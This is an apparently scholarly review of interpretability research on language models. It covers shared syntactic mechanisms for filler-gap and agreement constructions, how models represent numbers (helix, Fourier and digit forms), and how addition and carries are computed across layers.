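Two constructions could produce similar vectors in the residual stream through different attention heads, so finding a direction does not identify the components that produced it. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore patched whole heads and MLP blocks, which requires no training. They used the same seven types of filler-gap construction with a more varied vocabulary.

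In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the same three heads (L7H5, L7H6 and L9H2) stood out across the constructions. Early MLP blocks process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. The three heads also stood out in 20 natural sentences from the web. The pattern was different in a control task where the model had to complete "Paris is the capital of". In larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, the constructions also shared a small set of heads.

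Negative polarity items had no such common set. These are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a licensing context, so "No student liked any" can begin a sentence but "The student liked any" is odd. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight licensing contexts, including negation, conditionals and superlatives. With "no", the information reached the last position in earlier layers than in other contexts, and the most important heads and MLP blocks for conditionals differed from those for superlatives. They suggest that licensing depends on meaning as well as structure, in ways that vary between contexts. A model therefore may not use one mechanism for constructions that linguists group together.

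Patching whole heads is also imperfect evidence of a shared mechanism, because a head can matter for both clefts and questions while carrying different information in each. Transfer of a learned direction tests whether the information is the same, but successful transfer could be an artefact of the learning. Both kinds of evidence support a shared filler-gap mechanism, which makes the case for it stronger than either would alone.

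Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy rose or stayed at its ceiling on filler-gap sentences. It also rose on agreement when a distracting noun came before the verb, but not on negative polarity items. The improvement on agreement is unexpected because the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues built for a Pythia model of this size uses a different head, L13H7. The three earlier heads may supply information about sentence structure that L13H7 or other components use, but neither study traced such a link.

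### Whether kinds of agreement use the same units

Besides subject-verb agreement, English has determiner-noun agreement ("these books", not "these book") and anaphor agreement ("the girl hurt herself", not "himself"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared all 67 phenomena in BLiMP, including these three kinds of agreement, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units (coordinates of the residual stream) whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

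When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for one phenomenon in half, the units selected from each half overlapped by 63% to 95%, so the selection was stable. Phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while an agreement phenomenon and one unrelated to agreement shared 6% to 8%. Random sets would share about 1%. Because no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, the researchers argue against a general set of syntax units.

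The overlap does not establish a shared mechanism. One control replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences, which changed their meaning but kept them grammatical. The units that responded to this change had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to odd sentences in general.

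The ablation results also depend on the method. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Setting them to an average value lowered it by 7.9 points, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8. Each test ablated the units for one phenomenon and measured accuracy on that phenomenon. To show that subject-verb and anaphor agreement rely on the same units, researchers would need to ablate only the shared units and measure accuracy on both phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that this causal test remains to be done.

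### From transfer to an abstract rule

The filler-gap results offer a stronger case for abstraction, which rests on four premises:

1. A direction learned on some constructions makes the model expect a gap in another.
2. Shared words and shared continuations do not explain this effect.
3. The model itself uses the information along the direction, so the swap does not create a new effect.
4. What the constructions have in common along this direction is a filler that still needs its gap.

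If all four premises hold, the model represents the filler in a form that is not tied to one construction. The transfer experiments directly support the first premise, but the others need separate evidence.

#### Shared words

Most of the constructions that Boguraev and colleagues studied use "who" or "what", and their templates draw on similar nouns and verbs. Transfer was also stronger between constructions with the same type of filler. Kumon and Yanaka tested learned directions on new templates with an entirely different vocabulary, and the directions no longer worked reliably. This suggests that the directions found by distributed alignment search depended partly on the training words. Whole-component patching gave the same pattern with either vocabulary, so the evidence for shared heads does not depend on particular words. The evidence for a shared direction is more likely to depend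 on them.

#### Effects that the method creates

A learned direction can also change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described this as an interpretability illusion. A small example shows how it arises. Let Δ be the difference between the hidden states of two sentences, and let w give the sensitivity of the output to each coordinate. For small changes,

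effect of swapping the whole state = w · Δ

effect of swapping along a direction d of length one = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The sentences differ only in the first coordinate, and the output depends only on the second, so swapping the whole state has no effect. But swapping only the component along the diagonal d = (0.71, 0.71) changes the output by 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. This second swap turns part of the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which neither sentence would produce by itself.

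*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this problem is widespread. In six models with up to a billion parameters, swapping only a direction found by distributed alignment search moved the output significantly further than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, swapping a direction had an effect even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these direction effects were small. The excess comes largely from the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger changes in the output. Most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of swapping the whole state.

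The size of a transfer score is therefore poor evidence of how much the model itself relies on a direction. Boguraev and colleagues do not compare their scores with whole-state swaps, so the 10.8 at the verb may be inflated. Testing on new material gives some protection, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess in the last state before the output often disappeared when the test sentences came from a different construction or template. This objection does not apply to Kumon and Yanaka's patching results, because they involve no learned direction.

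In a follow-up, *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) trained a second direction for each original one, using the same sentence pairs with the labels reversed, and subtracted its score. This removes the part of the effect that the method can produce with arbitrary labels. They also tested sentences whose gaps vary in acceptability. People accept "I know what she looked down and saw" more readily than "I know what she hates art and loves", and the predictions of 25 language models correlated with human ratings of such sentences at 0.54 to 0.80.

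In three small models, directions learned on plain embedded questions had more effect on these paired verbs when the unmodified model assigned a higher probability to a gap. If the swap simply forced a full stop, its effect should not vary with that probability. The result supports the third premise and also shows a limit that a grammatical rule needs, because a filler's gap can occur only in certain positions.

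#### A waiting filler or an imminent gap

It is still unclear what the direction represents. Boguraev and colleagues also tested directions from single-clause sentences on longer ones, such as "Who did the nurse say that the man liked". Transfer was strong up to "nurse", where the two types of sentence are still alike. It dropped at "say" and rose clearly above the controls again only at "liked".

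A single variable for "a filler is waiting" should remain active throughout. The drop makes sense if the direction learned at the verb represents "a gap comes next", which is true after "liked" but not after "say". The high scores at the verb would then show that different constructions share the last step of predicting the gap. Better evidence that they also share a record of the filler comes from the transfer at earlier positions, where scores are much lower, and from the heads that carry information from the filler to the verb.

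## How models represent numbers

Grammatical number in English has only two values, so a single direction can store it. An operand such as 347 is harder to store, because a model must distinguish it from 346 and 348 as well as from 947 to add it correctly.

In the loosest sense, a vector encodes a number if some function can recover the number from it. Even random vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 would meet this condition, because a lookup table could recover each number, although the vectors for 27 and 28 would be no more alike than those for 27 and 940. A stricter condition is that the function, called a probe, also works on numbers it was not fitted to. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, applied this condition to the embeddings of number tokens and checked that their probes scored zero on random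 vectors and shuffled embeddings. Meeting the stricter condition still does not show that the model uses the information.

Researchers have proposed three main forms:

- Line: the vector moves in one direction as the number grows, so 347 is close to 348 and far from 947.
- Digits: separate parts of the vector store the units, tens and hundreds digits, so 347 shares two of its three parts with 947.
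- Fourier features: each component repeats with a fixed period. With a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 347 all have the same value.

### The generalised helix

A formula from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combines a line with Fourier features of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

h(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

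Here h(a) is the residual stream at the token for the number a, and C is a fitted matrix that maps the nine entries of B(a) to a vector of the stream's full size. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a point that goes around a circle once every T numbers. With only one period, the point would trace a helix, circling as it moved along a line. The generalised helix has four circles that share one line.

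For the number 27, the line stores 27 itself, and the circles store the following:

| Period T | Turns (27/T) | Angle after whole turns | Cosine, sine | What the angle stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 180° | −1.00, 0.00 | 27 is odd |
| 5 | 5.4 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | Remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | Units digit 7 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 97.2° | −0.13, 0.99 | Position between 0 and 99 |

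On the period-100 circle, 27 and 28 are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn one into the other. On the period-10 circle they are 36° apart. The period-100 circle therefore only has to place the number to within about five, because the period-10 circle gives the units digit. The period-2 and period-5 circles add no new information in principle, but neighbouring numbers are even further apart on them.

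### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the periods by running GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 360 consecutive integers and applying a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. The transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, showed peaks at 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they used 361 integers, because a transform of an odd number of points has no wave with a period of exactly 2. They also included a period of 100, partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. In their addition experiments, they used only operands from 0 to 99 so that every answer would be a single token in all the models they studied. Positions along the main axis of variation formed a nearly straight line from 0 to 99 but broke sharply from it at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents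 three-digit numbers differently.

They then fitted C by regression and tested the fit by patching. With the model running on a different sum, a′ + b, they replaced the vector at a′ with the vector that the formula gives for a, and measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose. They did the same for other tasks. These are the average increases in GPT-J at the best layer:

| Vector patched in | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
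|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vector for a | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector, while the polynomial recovers only 37%. Removing the linear term from the helix reduces its effect only slightly, probably because the period-100 circle already separates small numbers from large ones in this range. The helix also worked on numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted C to the activations, not to the output, so their method lacks the training objective that inflates effects in distributed alignment search.

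Operands in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. For division and for multiplication by 1.5, however, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so it leaves out something that GPT-J uses for those tasks. The formula is a good description of two-digit operands in addition and subtraction. (Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose that the models add by rotating these circles, a procedure known as the Clock algorithm.)

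Kadlčík and colleagues tested the periodic form on more models, using a probe with built-in sine and cosine waves. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread only four of the thousand number tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Probes built for a linear or binary form did worse. OLMo 2 32B had little periodic structure in its embeddings but got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition doesn't require periodic embeddings. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, call the periodic form almost perfectly universal, but they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B.

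### Fast and slow waves in addition

If short periods store remainders and long ones store approximate size, removing each should cause a different kind of error. Zhou, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260, reaching 99.7% accuracy, then measured how much each attention and MLP block added to the logit of every number token. For "Put together 15 and 93", one MLP block added more to the logits of even numbers, and other blocks added more to those of numbers near 108. Across the test set, the contributions had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

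They then filtered out the fast waves (periods of about 10 or less) or the slow ones from the blocks' outputs. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right units digit. Without fast waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6. These are the errors we would expect if the two kinds of wave store what the table for 27 suggests.

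The model learned these features from ordinary text, before it was trained on addition. GPT-2 XL's number embeddings already had the same periods after pretraining, and a version trained on addition from random weights did not develop them. GPT-2 Small, trained on addition from random weights, reached only 54% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained model's embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% with all five random seeds.

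### Whether digits, waves and a line are rivals

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store numbers digit by digit. They first point to the errors models make in addition. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. In Llama 3 8B, about 80% of wrong answers to sums with four to eight operands had one wrong digit, and it was often not the units digit.

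For each digit d, they trained a linear map P that takes the hidden vector h to a point on a circle:

P h ≈ [cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)]

The angle of the point gives the digit. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes read every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, although only Mistral splits numbers into digits. When Levy and Geva repeated the test in other bases, base 5 reached 67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral, and no other base exceeded 16%. Probes that treated the whole number as one position on a circle of 2,000 were correct less than 1% of the time.

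They also intervened in Llama 3 on prompts such as "375 + 0 =", moving the point that represents one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit's point, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Neither experiment distinguishes digits from Fourier features. The circle for the units digit is the period-10 component. A tens digit differs slightly from a period-100 component, because the digit jumps every ten numbers while the component changes smoothly. But if a probe rotates the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, the numbers 20 to 29 lie between 55.8° and 88.2°, which all round to 2 on a dial with one digit every 36°. A linear probe can therefore read a tens digit from a helix that has no separate part for it. Moving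 a number to the opposite side of the period-100 circle adds 50, as does adding 5 to its tens digit. The two representations do predict different errors. On the smooth circle, numbers ending in 0 or 9 are only 1.8° from being misread, so noise should cause most tens-digit errors in those numbers. If the model stores the tens digit separately, errors need not depend on the units digit.

The helix may also explain why the intervention on the units digit was rarely exact. Changing only the period-10 circle in the representation of 27 moves it towards 22, but the period-2 circle still encodes an odd number. Levy and Geva themselves suggest that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or that some information is passed on before the layer they edited.

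A straight line also describes how models represent numbers, but more roughly. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) used linear probes, whose estimates track a number's size but seldom give its exact value. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. Linear probes can still work because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range.

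Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary, since magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation and digits 8% to 15%. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the digit measure counted only how many digits a number has, not which ones, and every number above 9 in the test set ended in 0 or 5. A model also need not use the property that produces the largest differences in distance. Shifting vectors along the magnitude direction affected comparisons of quantities mainly in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest.

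A line representing numbers would have to be extremely precise to give exact sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums up to 100, fewer than 20% of the answers were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

### A periodic spectrum and readable remainders

Much of the case for Fourier features started from peaks in a spectrum, but Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that these peaks are weak evidence. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, recurrent models and older word embeddings. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often, but you can't tell from a number's count whether it is odd.

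A simple construction explains how this can happen. Give each number n from 0 to 999 a position on a line:

e(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · ⌊n/10⌋

where n mod 10 is the units digit and ⌊n/10⌋ is the rest of the number. Let A be 1. If B is 0.001, then 27 is at 7.002 and 37 at 7.003. All numbers ending in 7 lie together, and a linear probe can pick them out. If B is 20, then 27 is at 47, between 26 and 28, and 37 is at 67. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, one per digit, so it gets at most 10.9% right. The total power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases, because it depends only on A.

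In general, this power measures how far apart the averages for different remainders are. A probe also needs the numbers with the same remainder to lie close together:

separability = largest value, over all directions, of (variance between remainders / variance within remainders)

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and used linear probes to read n mod 10 from the embeddings. They varied the architecture and the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect reading:

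| Architecture | AdamW optimiser | Muon optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM | near 0 | not tested |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as a transformer's layers do, raised the LSTM's score to 39. Neither optimiser was better for every architecture.

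With a transformer and Muon, they then changed the training text. All the versions below produced nearly the same peaks:

| Training text | Score for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers within reach of one another | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced with sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
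| Each number replaced at random, frequencies kept | near 0 |

The peaks can arise just from how often each number occurs, but to make remainders readable, a model has to learn from the words and other numbers around each number.

Models trained only on addition depend on the tokeniser. With operands of up to nine digits, split into groups of three, remainders for 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfectly readable under both optimisers. Every output token there has to satisfy

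cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carryᵢ) mod 1000

so each step is itself a remainder problem. When every operand and sum fitted in one token, nothing had to wrap around, and the remainders stayed unreadable. The periods also follow the number system. Training on base-15 sums made remainders for 3, 5 and 15 readable, while base 16 gave none.

Large pretrained models pass this stricter test. In eight models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. DeepSeek-V3 also scored 84 for remainders after division by 7, while Llama 3 8B had no readable encoding of them. The helix formula has no period of 7, so DeepSeek-V3's embeddings contain structure that the formula leaves out.

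Probes can read remainders from a model's representations, but this does not by itself show that the model uses them. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained on the original text later learned addition faster than one trained on text whose numbers had been randomly replaced. But the replacement removed every link between numbers and their contexts, so the remainders may not explain the difference.

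### Numbers in several tokens, dates and names

Most of this evidence concerns numbers that fit in one token. A single vector can represent a longer number only if the last token gathers information from the earlier ones. Štefánik and colleagues tested this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with numbers of two to six tokens inserted into news text. Their periodic probe recovered the preceding token from the last token's vector with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A general-purpose probe recovered far less, so a probe's failure may reflect the probe's limits rather than missing information in the model.

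Fu and colleagues also read remainders from the last token of numbers up to 999,999. The score for division by 1,000 was 92 in Llama 3 8B, but this test is lenient because the last token of a six-digit number contains its last three digits, which are the remainder. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that digits form clusters arranged in a circle in the deeper layers of Gemma, which gives every digit its own token.

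Numbers are harder to decode from a model's activations in ordinary text than in arithmetic prompts. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on arithmetic prompts generalised poorly to natural language, while probes trained on natural language worked on both. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a similar drop for a linear probe on Mistral 7B, which predicted the logarithm of numbers with an R² above 0.998 in artificial prompts but only 0.51 in scientific papers, where numbers are used in many more ways.

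*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models represent months as a circle and historical years as a smooth curve. It traces both shapes to how often the words occur together, which for two months depends only on the interval between them. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that when a model was asked about people's birth years, it represented the years in order along a line before it had written any answer, though early years were less well ordered.

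Numbers can also be names, as 911 is for an emergency line. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models how similar pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 are. The distance between the numbers on a logarithmic scale alone explained 61% of the variation in the answers, and the number of characters that differ explained 21%. These shares were 41% and 31% when the prompt labelled the numbers as text strings, and 65% and 16% when it labelled them as integers. Context therefore changed how much each measure explained, but both still contributed.

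Marjieh and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of number and string, but some of the string-like part could come from the numerical representation itself. In one of their tests, a model had to choose whether 231 or 357 was closer to 331. The right answer is 357, but 231 and 331 differ by 100, so they have the same position on all four circles of the helix.

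## How an addition is carried out across layers and tokens

In "347 + 231 =", the operands are at different token positions, but the model predicts the answer from the vector at the last position, the equals sign. So information about both operands and the plus sign has to reach that position, and the model has to combine it there or on the way.

### The route from operands to answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, first traced this route in pretrained models, chiefly GPT-J. They used pairs of questions with the same operator and different operands, such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and "How much is 40 plus 13?". They then patched the output of one attention or MLP block at one token position from the first question into the run on the second. If r is the answer to the first question, r′ the answer to the second,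 and P\* a probability after the swap, the indirect effect is

IE = ½ · [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Suppose a swap raises the probability of r from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of r′ from 0.8 to 0.4 (invented numbers). The two terms are 4 and 1, so the indirect effect, which is their average, is 2.5.

In GPT-J, the effects were large in three places: the first MLP at the operand tokens, the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layers 19 and 20 at the last token. Changing the operator instead of the operands produced a similar pattern.

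These effects alone don't show whether a block carries the operands or the result, because both differ between the two questions. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A block that carries the operands should still have an effect, while one that carries only the result, 32, should have almost none. They added up log(IE + 1) over all MLPs and calculated how much of the total came from the second half of the layers at the last token:

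| Pairs of questions | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% |
| Same answer | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% |

The pattern for attention hardly changed. This is good evidence that attention brings the operands to the last position and that the later MLPs there add the result.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether the late MLPs mattered simply because the answer was a number. They asked GPT-J to retrieve a number from a prompt saying that Paul has so many of one thing and so many of another, and the late MLPs' share was only 8.7%. For factual questions it was 4.2%. When they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on sums with three operands until it got about 40% right, the late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

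### How late the operands can move

Patching shows which blocks matter, but a model might still need many other exchanges between tokens. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, removed as many of these exchanges as they could from Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. On prompts of the form "A + B + C =", with operands up to 100, this much was enough:

1. In layers 0 to 14, no token receives information about the particular numbers at other positions.
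2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to every position, while other tokens can attend only to themselves. (All tokens can also attend to the marker that opens the text, without which the model fails.)
3. In layers 17 to 31, the last token can no longer attend to the operands and finishes the computation alone.

For the first stage, each token's vector after layer 14 was replaced with its average over prompts that have the same token in the same place. In "42 + 20 + 15 =", the vector at 20 becomes the average for prompts with 20 as the second operand and various first operands. This average keeps the value 20 and the information that this is an addition, but loses the 42.

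The reduced model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. When the tokens had to wait one layer longer, accuracy collapsed. Accuracy also dropped sharply in the otherwise intact model when the last token couldn't attend to the other tokens in layer 15 alone. Llama therefore doesn't need to add A and B at the position of B and then add C, although its design allows this. It also needs few of the attention heads in layers 15 and 16. Accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of the 64. Three of the important heads each attend mainly to a different operand.

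The first 15 layers are still necessary. When Mamidanna and colleagues replaced these layers' output with the raw embeddings, or processed each token in isolation, the model got every answer wrong. The researchers suggest that the early layers recognise the structure of the problem, but the model may also have failed because the later layers received vectors unlike their usual inputs.

The reduced model works less well on other tasks. It kept 85.4% of Llama's correct answers on two-operand addition and 71.0% on multiplication. It kept all of them on the prompt "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% on a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies and 0.1% on a line of Python code. The full model gets over 99% of these right. Such prompts presumably require more exchange between tokens, for example to work out that the answer requires addition.

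The two-layer transfer also seems specific to Llama. Pythia-6.9B needed seven layers of transfer and GPT-J needed eight, and their reduced versions kept only 62% and 65% of the correct additions.

### Changing one operand or the operator

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, changed one element of the prompt at a time. Their main model, GPT-NeoX-20B, correctly answered 97% of additions with numbers up to 99 and 79% of those with larger numbers. While it processed "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", they replaced the output of one attention block at the last token with that block's output for "78 + 93" or "78 − 62". Replacements in layers 12 to 19 had the most effect. Using the output from the subtraction prompt at layer 14 lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%, so information about the operator takes much the same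 route through the model as information about the operands.

They also used early decoding, often called the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer to see which token it favours at that point. Together with the earlier studies, their results give the same order of events in three models:

| Model | Layers | Operands reach the last position | Answer |
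|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | Layers 11–18 | Largest MLP effects around layers 19–20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layers 15–16 | Usually among the top three tokens from about layer 24 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | Layers 12–19 | Top token around layers 32–34 for small sums, only in the last layer for larger ones |

The last column combines different measurements, so the layer numbers in it are not directly comparable.

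Early decoding also suggested that in 64% of cases only one of the two operands became the top candidate at the last token. Baeumel and colleagues propose that GPT-NeoX treats this operand as the argument of a function and gradually transforms the other, which it represents less explicitly. The evidence for this is weak, because early decoding detects information only when it has the form of an output token. For example, the plus sign appeared in the decoding at layer 37, although swapping the operator already had an effect at layer 14. The model could likewise be using the other operand without it ever appearing as a token.

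### One digit at a time

Llama 3 writes 578 as a single token, but Baeumel and colleagues report in *Modular Arithmetic* that largely separate groups of MLP neurons control the units, tens and hundreds digits. To find the units group, they selected neurons whose activation differs between pairs of units digits, such as 7 + 1 and 1 + 2, but is similar across sums with the same pair. They did the same for the tens and hundreds.

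To test a group, they ran the model on one sum and gave only these neurons the activations from another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, swapping it should change 578 to 573. The model switched to exactly the intended number in the following shares of additions:

| Model | Units swapped | Tens swapped | Hundreds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
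| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the intended answer by 46 percentage points and that of every other combination of old and new digits by about 5 points or less. Swapping the units group was less selective. It raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 points, but also raised that of the answer with both new units and new tens by 11. In each of the three swaps, another 25 to 30 points went to numbers that don't combine digits from the two answers, so the swaps partly disrupted the computation.

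The groups are also large, and about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B belong to one of them. The researchers reported each group at the selection threshold that worked best, which probably makes the results look somewhat stronger than they are. The experiment shows that different neurons influence each digit differently, but it does not isolate a small circuit for any digit.

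These sums had no carries. In a separate test, the researchers took the units group's activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted them into 347 + 231. This raised the probability of 572 much more than that of 582, which would include the carry. The units group therefore supplies the digit 2 but mostly not the carry, so other components must pass the carry to the tens.

### Carries and look-ahead

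Let tᵢ be the sum of the operands' digits at position i, counting the units as position 0, and let cᵢ be the carry into that position, with c₀ = 0. The digit of the answer and the next carry are

sᵢ = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

Each carry depends on the one before, but models that write one digit per token need c₂ first. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models look ahead by only one digit, using the sum of the tens digits and ignoring the units. Two sums show when this works:

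- 147 + 293 = 440. The tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds receive a carry of 1 whatever the units are. The model can write 4.
- 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds receive a carry only if the tens do. Here 7 + 5 makes 12, and the carry passes through the tens to the hundreds. A model that ignores the units has to guess between 3 and 4.

They tested 100 sums of each kind. Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time, unlike Llama 3. The models got the first digit right this often:

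| Sum of the tens digits | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Below 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Above 9 | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma make errors almost entirely where the proposal predicts, including in sums with no carry. Probe results are also consistent with the proposal, as probes at every layer recovered the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time just before the two models wrote the hundreds digit.

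However, the proposal is too strict. A model that ignored the units would get half of the difficult sums right, but Mistral and Gemma got 71% to 86%. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that one-digit look-ahead should give the right first digit 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% for Mistral and 97.1% for Gemma. But their calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits, 0 to 18, as equally common. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so guessing on those pairs would give 95% overall, and Gemma does better than that. Both models seem to use some information about the units, but unreliably.

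With more operands, a carry can be larger than 1, and its value is uncertain in more cases. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3 depending on the units. As the number of operands grows, Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit declines roughly as the look-ahead rule predicts, though it is somewhat lower than predicted for sums of eight or more numbers.

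Llama 3 has the same weakness at the boundary between tokens. It writes a six-digit answer as two three-digit tokens. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write 223 first, but the hundreds digits add up to 9, so they carry into the thousands only because the tens carry into them. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums like this, but not for sums in which the hundreds digits produced the carry themselves. Llama 3 therefore handles carries well within a token but uses only about one digit beyond it.

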